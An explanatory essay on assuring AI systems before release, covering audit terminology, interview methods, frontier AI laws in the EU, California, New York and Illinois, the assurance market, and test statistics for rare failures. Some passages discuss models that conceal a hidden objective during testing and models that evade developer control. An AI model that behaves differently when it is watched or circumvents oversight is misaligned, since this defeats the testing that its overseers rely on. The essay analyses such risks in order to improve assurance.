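# What can be assured about an AI system before release, and what practitioners count as enough

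## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and how are the people who do it studied?

AI assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence that a stated claim about an AI system is true. Regulators, insurers, companies that buy AI systems and people who have to deal with those systems want that confidence, and developers, testers, auditors and safety engineers try to supply it. The term comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before AI, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Because no formula determines how much evidence is enough to release a system, people have to decide, and researchers have begun to interview and survey them to find out how they do it.

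### Confidence in what, exactly?

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE, gives the most exact definition of assurance: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that specifies a property, limits on the property's value, limits on the uncertainty about that value, a duration, and the conditions under which the statement applies. A request to assure "the system" is therefore incomplete until somebody writes down which claim about the system they mean.

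Suppose an online retailer runs a chat agent that handles refund requests. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as writing replies. The retailer's engineers built it on a general-purpose language model rented from another company. The agent reads a customer's order history, applies the retailer's refund policy and can send money through a payment tool. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires staff approval for anything above £200. The agent can go wrong by paying a refund that the policy forbids or by refusing one that the retailer owes.

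"The agent is safe" is too vague to assure. A more specific claim would be that from November to January, in English-language chats on the retailer's website, the agent pays a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations, and that the retailer is 95% confident of that figure. This claim does not cover February, chats in Polish or refunds wrongly refused.

Evaluating the agent means measuring what it does under stated conditions. The engineers might run 2,000 scripted chats, with colleagues posing as dishonest customers in a quarter of them, and count 6 forbidden refunds. That gives a rate of 0.3% for this version of the agent on these chats. It is only a limited guide to the rate with real customers, partly for statistical reasons.

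To verify is to check whether a specific claim holds, for example that no refund above £200 goes out without staff approval. If the limit sits in the payment software, outside the model, an engineer can read the code, try to send £201 and get a fairly firm answer. If the limit exists only as an instruction to the model, checking it means doing more evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of legal provisions, makes the same distinction between measuring what a model does and checking claims about it. The study counts a provision only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check a specified thing. A duty to audit once a year does not qualify if it doesn't specify what the audit examines, and many purchase contracts would presumably fail the same test.

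An audit is an examination against stated criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. For the refund agent, an outside firm might take the retailer's written policy as its criteria, draw 300 refunds from the payment log and ask the staff how they approve the large ones. It might find that they click "approve" without reading, which no test of the agent itself would have turned up. (The public often believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor undertook to examine; Brundage and colleagues call this the expectations gap.)

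An assurance case combines such pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, for one claim in one setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The retailer might argue that forbidden refunds are rare because the scripted chats produced few of them, those chats resemble the real ones, and the payment software stops the largest errors. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. For example, the engineers may have written the scripts before the retailer started selling furniture, which customers return for different reasons. Safety engineers have notations for such arguments and routines for reviewing them, but the basic idea doesn't depend on either.

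Practitioners do not keep to these definitions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found no common vocabulary for assessing AI risks, and Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025) still found people using "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Even writers who define the terms carefully disagree. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues hold that an audit looks mainly at outcomes, usually after deployment and with a punitive aim, whereas assurance also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. Brundage and colleagues include in auditing much of what Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues reserve for assurance. So when an interviewee says "we audit our models", the researcher has to ask what the team does.

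### Who decides, and when

How much assurance is enough depends on the decision it supports. ISO/IEC/IEEE give the general rule that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they demand. The retailer can accept thin evidence for an agent that only drafts refunds for staff to send, but should want much more before the agent sends money by itself. Some risk remains either way. At £40 each, three forbidden refunds in 1,000 chats cost the retailer £120, which it may knowingly accept as residual risk. A wrongly refused refund costs the customer, who had no part in the decision to accept that risk.

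The company that trains the language model is the developer here. It decides whether to release the model, with which safeguards, and what to tell its customers about its tests. The retailer is the deployer, and it decides whether to connect the payment tool, where to set the limit and when to bring in staff. These roles can overlap, because Brundage and colleagues also count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a leading model's capabilities, for instance by giving it tools. An assessor decides whether the evidence supports the claim and whether they had enough access to judge. A regulator decides what evidence to require and when to step in. Customers decide whether to rely on the agent and whether to complain, although they have little choice about relying on it if they can find no other way to get a refund. Kim and colleagues would add the organisation's leaders,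 the system's designers and communities that are affected by the system but don't use it.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers, deployers and third-party providers as groups that may carry out assurance. It also records a complaint from the providers that they cannot get the information they need. Bogen describes the trade-off behind that complaint. Insiders have direct access to the system but a stake in the result, while the most independent assessors can ask any question but may have access to much less information.

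Each of these parties decides more than once. Suppose the developer releases its model in January. In April the retailer builds the agent on it and opens the chat to customers. In July the developer replaces the model with a newer version, and in September the retailer raises the limit from £200 to £500. The January tests covered a model with no payment tool, and the April tests covered a model that the agent no longer uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding have a validity period and explicit assumptions, and that it lapse when an assumption fails. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes reassessment at set stages, at fixed intervals or after a significant change. It notes that it is hard to tell when a change is significant, which is why many schemes also set a fixed date for reassessment.

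Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company like the retailer is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model its system is built on. The refund agent is also a continuously operating service, a case that ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly exclude from their vocabulary.

### From a conversation to a finding

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had contributed to real assurance cases. They report that the most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, searching for defeaters, and comparison with checklists. The researchers had to make several choices to get from the interviews to this result.

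Researchers can't choose people at random from a list of everyone who assures AI systems, because no such list exists. Instead, they use purposive sampling, choosing people for what they are likely to know, and often snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. Snowball sampling reaches people who would ignore a stranger's email, but it also tends to stay among people who know one another and may think alike. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, the researchers started with their own professional network, then sought variety in role, experience and country, and ended up with 18 interviewees.

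Interview studies also depend on who agrees to take part. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) studied programmers who write structured specifications for AI coding agents. The researchers contacted 123 people on LinkedIn, Reddit and GitHub, received 12 more responses to a public announcement, and conducted 21 interviews. The median interview lasted 55 minutes, and people who agree to that probably care more about the subject than people who don't reply. The researchers also included only people who had used the method, which makes sense for studying how they use it but means the study can't estimate how many people do.

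The findings also depend on whom a study recruits. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one largely enterprise-minded group named evaluation more than any other mechanism, while people in safety-critical fields described formal frameworks, such as a standard for AI in road vehicles.

Most of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has a list of topics and open questions but may change their order and follow up on a surprising answer. For *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026), researchers tried their questions on two people, reworded some and discarded both pilot interviews. Flexible questioning makes it harder to interpret how many interviewees mention something. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, researchers asked everyone the basic questions, but asked developers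 more about technical capability and clinicians more about daily use. If seven people in such a study mention a problem, readers need to know whether the interviewer raised it with seven people or with twenty, and those who didn't mention it don't necessarily disagree.

Researchers also have to judge when to stop interviewing. They usually stop at saturation, the point at which new interviews no longer produce new themes. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents for software engineering, researchers saw saturation approaching after 18 interviews and stopped after two more yielded no major new findings. The 20 interviewees worked at 12 organisations, so some were colleagues describing the same workplace.

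Researchers turn the transcripts into findings by coding them, which means marking each relevant passage with a short label, such as "stops testing at deadline", and later grouping the labels into themes. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) follows a widely used sequence of six steps: get to know the transcripts, label them, look for themes, review the themes, define and name them, and write up the results. The 21 interviews on specifications yielded 412 detailed labels.

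Two readers may label the same passage differently, so many teams have a second person code some transcripts and measure the agreement. The raw percentage flatters them. Suppose two coders read 100 passages, each applies a label to 20 of them, and they agree on 90. Had they scattered their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 ($0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes that chance agreement:

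$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.69$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Some teams check consistency in another way. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), on junior programmers, researchers built their list of codes from nine interviews and applied it to four that a second interviewer had held, and they needed no new codes. That is decent evidence that the list was broad enough. It does not tell us whether two people would put the same code on the same sentence, and the team had a rule against adding codes unless the old ones plainly failed.

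Some researchers now have an AI system conduct their interviews. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes two trials of this and treats the claim that such interviews are equivalent to those conducted by humans as untested.

### What a count can bear

In a survey, everyone answers the same fixed questions. A survey can reach hundreds of people, gives a clear denominator for percentages, and allows comparisons between groups. But researchers cannot follow up by asking what a respondent means by "audit", and they get only the answers the survey's design leaves room for. They therefore often combine surveys with interviews. *Let the Agent Do It?* used interviews to design its survey. *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026) started with a survey, then used 12 interviews to learn why people had ranked design principles as they did.

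Interview papers often report counts as well, and readers are tempted to treat them as survey results. Imagine that 12 of 19 interviewees hold some view. (The 19 matches Diemert and colleagues' sample; the 12 is invented.) That is 63%, but a different 19 would have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show how much a proportion could vary by chance, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

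With $\hat{p} = 12/19$, $n = 19$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to about 81%, so anywhere from a minority of practitioners to four in five might hold the view. With 120 out of 190, the interval would shrink to roughly 56% to 70%. Both calculations assume random sampling, which these studies did not use. A larger sample would not correct the resulting bias. If people with strong views are twice as likely to answer, a survey of 2,000 will produce a narrow interval around a distorted estimate.

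Small samples are better for showing that a view exists than for estimating how common it is. If one practitioner in ten holds a view, 19 random interviews have an 86% chance of including at least one such person ($1 - 0.9^{19}$), and purposive sampling may raise that chance. That person can also explain the reasoning behind the view, which is usually the purpose of the interview. An interview study can support well the claim that some safety engineers reject this kind of evidence for a particular reason, but not the claim that most of them reject it.

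The date of the fieldwork matters more here than in most subjects. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so by their definition most of the systems discussed in an interview from early 2025 were no longer frontier AI by late 2026. Publication adds months or years of delay. Someone who had only used a chatbot when interviewed may have had a reasonable opinion about whether agents should handle money, and may since have changed it. Opinions about how to structure an argument probably go out of date more slowly.

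People also describe their work as they remember it, or as it ought to be. A manager at the retailer might sincerely tell an interviewer that the team always runs the full set of test chats before an update, while the release log shows that two of the last nine updates went out without them. Some researchers send their conclusions back to the interviewees for correction, as *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* did. This catches misunderstandings, but the manager's mistake would remain unless somebody checked the log. Auditors can ask for approval emails and decision records, or watch an employee go through the procedure, and Brundage and colleagues list all of these as things a company might open to them. Interviewers seldom get that access. The errors probably make the process sound more careful than it was, since few people understate their own care to an interviewer. A developer's admission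 that she released something on evidence she thought too thin therefore deserves more weight than a colleague's account of a thorough process.

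## What guarantees do laws, buyers and the public ask for?

Laws on the most powerful AI models require developers to look for dangers, reduce them and, in three American states, publish an account of what they did. These laws do not require proof that a model is safe. Members of the public tell researchers they want something simpler, a sign from someone independent that they can trust the system. Few companies that buy AI pay for such a sign, although they could.

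### What the statutes require

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The text in RGPD's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks.

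These duties require providers to carry out activities. The duty to mitigate also goes some way towards requiring results, since a provider that found a grave risk and did nothing would break the article, but the article sets no level of risk that a model must stay under. Providers can rely on codes of practice or European standards for the detail. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the wording of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. In Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the legislators noted that people might understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

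California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

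A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages such risks. By the day of release it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it can presumably report that it used none. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but the legislature left the developer to decide what is adequate.

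California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Failing to follow one's own framework counts as a violation, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. The law's closest provision to a guarantee about the model itself is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis for the California Legislature called the approach "very light-touch".

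New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with California's law and parts of the EU's as rules under which developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act borrows many of its duties from California and New York and adds a yearly audit from 2028. Large developers must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) expects the three state laws to work as a national standard, because developers will deploy their models in those states anyway.

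| Law | What the developer must do | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, test it adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks | Names no outside auditor | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries by release | None required; must disclose any | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Assess risks and disclose how it manages them | No audit | 1 January 2027 |
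| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Yearly independent audit of compliance | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the audit in detail, though the signed text may differ. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

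An auditor could perhaps check a developer's compliance with its own framework without testing the model. Suppose the framework promises to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 40 correctly. The auditor can check that the developer asked the questions, counted properly and added the safeguards when the model scored 55. A compliance audit largely doesn't cover whether 200 questions can reveal the danger or whether 40 is a sensible limit. But the section that the auditor has to check also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds for publishing that the risk was low. Nobody will know how far auditors can pursue that question until they have tried it and, probably, courts have ruled on it.

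None of this gives the online retailer much assurance about its refund agent. The retailer doesn't train a frontier model, and three forbidden refunds of £40 do not count as a catastrophe. It can read what the model's developer published about weapons and cyberattacks, but for a claim about refunds in English-language chats, it has to rely on its contract with the developer, its own tests or an assessor it pays.

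### Do the laws demand more than anybody can check?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that they do, and call the shortfall the audit gap. For each law or guideline $i$, they identify $A_i$, the access to a model that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and $V_i$, the access that independent verifiers can currently get. Both lie on a scale with five levels:

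1. behavioural: putting questions to the model and reading its answers;
2. outside-the-box: also reading documents about the model;
3. grey-box: examining some of what happens inside the model, usually under a confidentiality agreement;
4. white-box: having the model's full weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the training process;
5. state-embedded: verification by a government with legal power over the developer.

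The audit gap is the interval from $V_i$ to $A_i$. Seth and Sankarapu colour an instrument green if $V_i \geq A_i$. If $V_i < A_i$, they colour it amber when special access arrangements could close the gap, and red when the tools that verifiers now use at scale could not close it. They set $V_i$ to the highest level that outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

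They coded 21 rows, made up of 17 national and international instruments and four comparators. Their table has three red rows: the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen rows are amber, including Article 55. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. (The EU has since postponed its duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.)

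Seth and Sankarapu worry most about claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model without one. If a law required developers to prove such a claim and accepted only test results as proof, it would demand something nobody can check.

Article 55 requires evaluation and mitigation, but not a guarantee that a model has no hidden objective. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53, the Californian law, uses the words "hidden objective". SB 53 does treat evading human control as a catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer could still comply if it published that it had tested for this, found some worrying signs, added monitoring and remained unsure.

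In their coding of SB 53, Seth and Sankarapu record a transparency report as the explicit requirement. From this they infer an "implicit technical assumption" that developers can establish the absence of certain dangers well enough to make the report meaningful. The red colour in their coding is based on this inference. They are open about this, and they accept that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains. They also allow that legislators may have chosen to regulate process because nobody could verify the outcome.

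The colours also fit the formula badly. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same entry for access, behavioural testing plus documents, yet one is amber and the other red. Eight of the amber rows, including Japan's guidelines, assume only behavioural access. Verifiers have this access, which is the lowest level on the scale, so the formula would make all eight green. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have compared verifiers' access with what people would like the evidence to show, rather than with the evidence each instrument accepts. They also checked only four rows against the legal text, and they wrongly describe one of these, SB 53, as having no civil penalties.

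A narrower finding survives and still matters. People who read a transparency report will want to conclude that the model lacks certain dangers, and outside verifiers don't have the access to check that conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is evidence from inside the model, such as a simple classifier trained to detect deception from the model's internal activity. Their reading of the laws makes this remedy look more urgent than the statutes do, but they propose only a voluntary pilot. If it fails, they would have governments narrow the claims that developers must support.

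Seth and Sankarapu saw the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 as a retreat from verification. Illinois has since partly reversed that retreat. The Illinois audit relies mainly on documents, which the auditor has a right to see, so it would probably be green on their scale for the claim it covers, that the developer obeyed the statute and followed its own framework.

That is little use to somebody who takes "independently audited" to mean "safe". This is the expectations gap again, which accountants have struggled with for decades. Carl Liggio called it "the accountant's legal Waterloo" in 1974. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish it from their audit gap, which compares what a law presumes with the access verifiers have and leaves out readers' expectations. But the statutes presume less than Seth and Sankarapu suppose, so the accountants' concept may describe the situation better. Giving verifiers more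 access would narrow the audit gap, but it wouldn't help a reader who sees the signature on an Illinois audit report and never looks at what the auditor examined.

### What buyers and the public say

The best evidence about expectations comes from Britain. For *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. It also commissioned focus groups with 35 members of the public, an economic analysis of the market, and interviews with 30 senior leaders in self-driving and connected vehicles, financial services and recruitment.

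In the survey, 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems comply with existing UK regulations. The survey had enough respondents to keep sampling error below three percentage points either way, but self-selection may still distort the figure.

The same respondents knew some forms of assurance better than others. Nearly all were familiar with risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%), which companies already use for other purposes. Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) and conformity assessments (61%). Only 37% knew of model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, and 35% knew of red teaming, a common name for adversarial testing. Article 55 and SB 53 thus produce evidence in forms that about two-thirds of these potential buyers did not recognise by name. The share who don't recognise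 these terms has probably fallen since 2024 because the press now writes so much about AI testing, but buyers who recognise a term may still be unable to judge the result.

Terminology was also a problem in the interviews. A developer of autonomous vehicles asked, "what does 'safe' actually mean?" People in financial services preferred to talk about risk management and governance. The economic analysis suggested that most organisations seeking assurance do so mainly to protect their reputation.

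The members of the public in the focus groups cared a great deal about who does the assuring, and did not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. One woman said, "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff." Most participants did not want to study the evidence. They looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a certification mark, and wanted more detail only for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. It makes sense to want independent assurance without wanting to read the evidence. Few passengers read an aircraft's inspection records, but most would object if the manufacturer were the only inspector. The groups included 35 people, so they can't show how common these views are.

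A certification mark is easy to read because it leaves out which claim the assessor checked and under what conditions, but without those details a customer may expect too much. A mark on the refund agent might mean that it rarely pays forbidden refunds, but the customer would probably take it to mean that the agent treats people fairly. This problem was still hypothetical in Britain in 2024, when DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

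### Why companies buy so little independent assurance

DSIT's economists counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Of these firms, 225 are AI developers and only 84 specialise in assurance. The specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the gross value added. In a government study published in 2023, there were only 17 specialists, although some of the growth since then may come from counting differently. The economists put the gap between current turnover and possible demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a range wide enough to suggest that the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions. DSIT, which wants the market to grow, also projects a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 by assuming that recent growth continues.

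Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, was more pessimistic in March 2026. Its *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* described demand for independent assurance as "currently low" and reported that buyers ask for monitoring after deployment less than for any other service. Its fuller analysis, *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, drew on a 2025 workshop. One participant came from Armilla, which sells AI insurance (Wahl, 2026, *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*). People who sell a service tend to think that others buy too little of it. They also know how often customers ask for it, so their view deserves some weight, but a survey of buyers' spending would be stronger evidence.

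The laws partly explain the weak demand for independent assurance. Partnership on AI names regulation, liability and market expectations as the forces that lead organisations to seek it, but none of the four laws in the table requires an independent audit before 2028. Illinois will then require one only from developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. Companies that only use AI can conclude from the four laws that nobody expects them to hire an assessor. A voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported.

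Many of them would also lose money on it. Suppose an outside assessment of the refund agent costs £20,000. Forbidden refunds cost the retailer about £120 per 1,000 chats. Even if the assessment led to changes that stopped every one of them, the agent would have to handle some 167,000 chats before the retailer broke even:

$$\frac{£20{,}000}{£120} \times 1{,}000 \approx 167{,}000$$

This calculation leaves out wrongly refused refunds, because customers bear that loss. Customers might have gained most from the assessment, but they have no say in whether the retailer orders it. They could shop elsewhere if they knew how the agent behaved, but DSIT found that consumers' buying decisions give companies no clear signal about which risks matter. That leaves the retailer with little to protect except its reputation, which fits what the economic analysis found about buyers' motives. Greater legal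 liability would change the calculation by making the retailer bear some of the customers' losses.

A company that does want assurance can't easily tell a careful assessor from a careless one, because there are no settled standards for assessors. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could cause harm. A buyer who can't judge quality may reasonably choose the cheaper firm, which makes it hard for careful firms to recover the cost of their extra work. Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as assessors improve, but someone has to pay for that improvement before the demand arrives.

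Access poses a similarly circular problem. Outside assessors need to see models and documents to produce assessments worth buying, but developers have little reason to give them access while few customers insist on it. Partnership on AI thinks pressure from buyers and the public may eventually help, but that governments may have to step in. Developers are the assurance suppliers the public trusts least, yet they are also the largest group of suppliers in the UK, which DSIT noted may be partly because they have access to their own systems.

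Demand may be somewhat stronger than these accounts suggest. A bank that pays consultants to review a lending model probably classifies the work as risk management, and it might tell a researcher that it buys no AI assurance, even though the reviewers may be independent and thorough. Some companies also do such reviews themselves, which satisfies their managers even if it would not satisfy the focus groups.

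An insurer that has to pay for AI failures has its own reason to want a competent assessment. Partnership on AI expects insurers to increase demand for assurance in the long run but expects little help from them soon, because insurance depends on many of the same things that assurance still lacks. It also expects insurance to cover mainly legal liability. Insurers would then have little reason to ask for an assessment of harms for which nobody can successfully sue.

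## What can be established before release, and what cannot?

Before release, testers can show that a system is able to do something and put an upper limit on how often it fails at a defined task. With enough money, they can get that limit quite low, though rarely as low as people want for fatal failures. Ordinary testing cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. Between these extremes, how well a developer can support a claim depends on the kind of claim.

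### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example for the refund agent | Evidence that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a capability | It can handle a refund request in Polish | A few genuine successes |
| Bounded error rate on a defined task | It pays forbidden refunds in fewer than 1 in 200 chats | Many tests that resemble real use |
| Robustness to a specified attack | It rejects a particular kind of forged receipt | That attack, tried repeatedly and with variations |
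| Absence of a capability | It cannot find a way to pay more than £200 without staff approval | Failed attempts by skilled, well-equipped testers, which give weak support |
| Absence of a hidden objective | It has no aim that it pursues only when nobody is checking | No behavioural test; perhaps evidence from inside the model |

A tester can settle a presence claim with a good example, plus a few repeats to rule out luck. An absence claim covers every prompt, tool and trick that anybody might try, so no single observation can prove it. Suppose testers spend a week trying to make the agent pay out more than £200 without approval, and fail 500 times. If somebody then gets it to send £300 as two payments of £150, the claim that it won't pay out more than £200 without approval is false, despite the 500 failed attempts.

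A failed attempt is also ambiguous. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (roughly, what it would usually succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (what it tends to do). A model that doesn't produce a working cyberattack may be unable to, or it may have refused, misread the request or held back. The transcript may look much the same in each case, but only inability supports a claim that the capability is absent.

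Seth and Sankarapu sort claims in a similar way. They rate behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present or that bias and robustness failures are limited, but not that deception or hidden objectives are absent. They accept tests as sufficient evidence that a system lacks a narrow capability, but not that it lacks a catastrophic one. The logic of testing is the same for both, but a mistake about a catastrophic capability would do more harm, and other people will try harder to find the success that the testers missed.

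### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose the retailer improves its agent and then runs 3,000 new test chats without a single forbidden refund. To see what follows, let $p$ be the probability of a forbidden refund in any one chat, and assume that $p$ is the same in every chat and that the chats don't influence one another. The probability that $n$ chats in a row are all clean is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

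The higher the true failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

With $n = 3{,}000$ the limit is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. If the agent handles 50,000 conversations a day, the clean record is compatible with about 50 forbidden refunds a day, which at £40 each would cost the retailer £2,000. The agent may make far fewer mistakes, or none, but the retailer can't rule out 50 a day at that level of confidence.

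To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 tests with no failures. Even that rate would allow a forbidden refund every other day. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, and the retailer would then need about 474,000 tests in total.

The same arithmetic shows that the retailer's test results don't support its original claim, made with 95% confidence, that forbidden refunds occur in fewer than 1 in 200 chats. Its engineers counted 6 in 2,000, or 1 in 333, which is below the limit, but an agent that failed in exactly 1 chat in 200 would do that well about 13% of the time. The 95% upper limit for 6 failures in 2,000 is roughly 1 in 170, which is higher than the 1 in 200 the retailer claimed.

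### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who build aircraft and railway systems faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a single system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

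In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to confirm, by running the software, that a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing once, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years. They concluded that nobody could measure reliability at that level by statistical testing.

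They found an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested much faster than real time. A flight computer takes in ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test it at ten inputs a second, it would need only about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. Software agents are fairly well suited to this kind of testing. The retailer can run thousands of scripted chats at once, and nobody dies if the agent gets one wrong, so testing to a target of 1 in 100,000 is expensive but possible.

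Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After a period $t_0$ without failure, the probability of getting through a further period $t$ without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A clean record of any length therefore gives even odds of another clean stretch of the same length. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean chats would give even odds that the next 3,000 are clean too, and at 50,000 chats a day, the agent would handle those in less than an hour and a half. The rule is pessimistic because it assumes no prior opinion about the agent, and few engineers have no opinion about something they built. But it shows how little confidence a test record supports by itself.

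Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a system improves, because engineers find the most frequent faults early. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, engineers needed 6,380 units of running time to reach an estimated average of 289 units between failures. Reaching an average of 1,054 took 74,364 units, which is nearly twelve times the testing for less than four times the reliability. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

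Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought the problem to machine learning in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the zero-failure formula, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The fleet would need about 400 years to estimate the rate to within 20%, assuming the cars were about as safe as human drivers.

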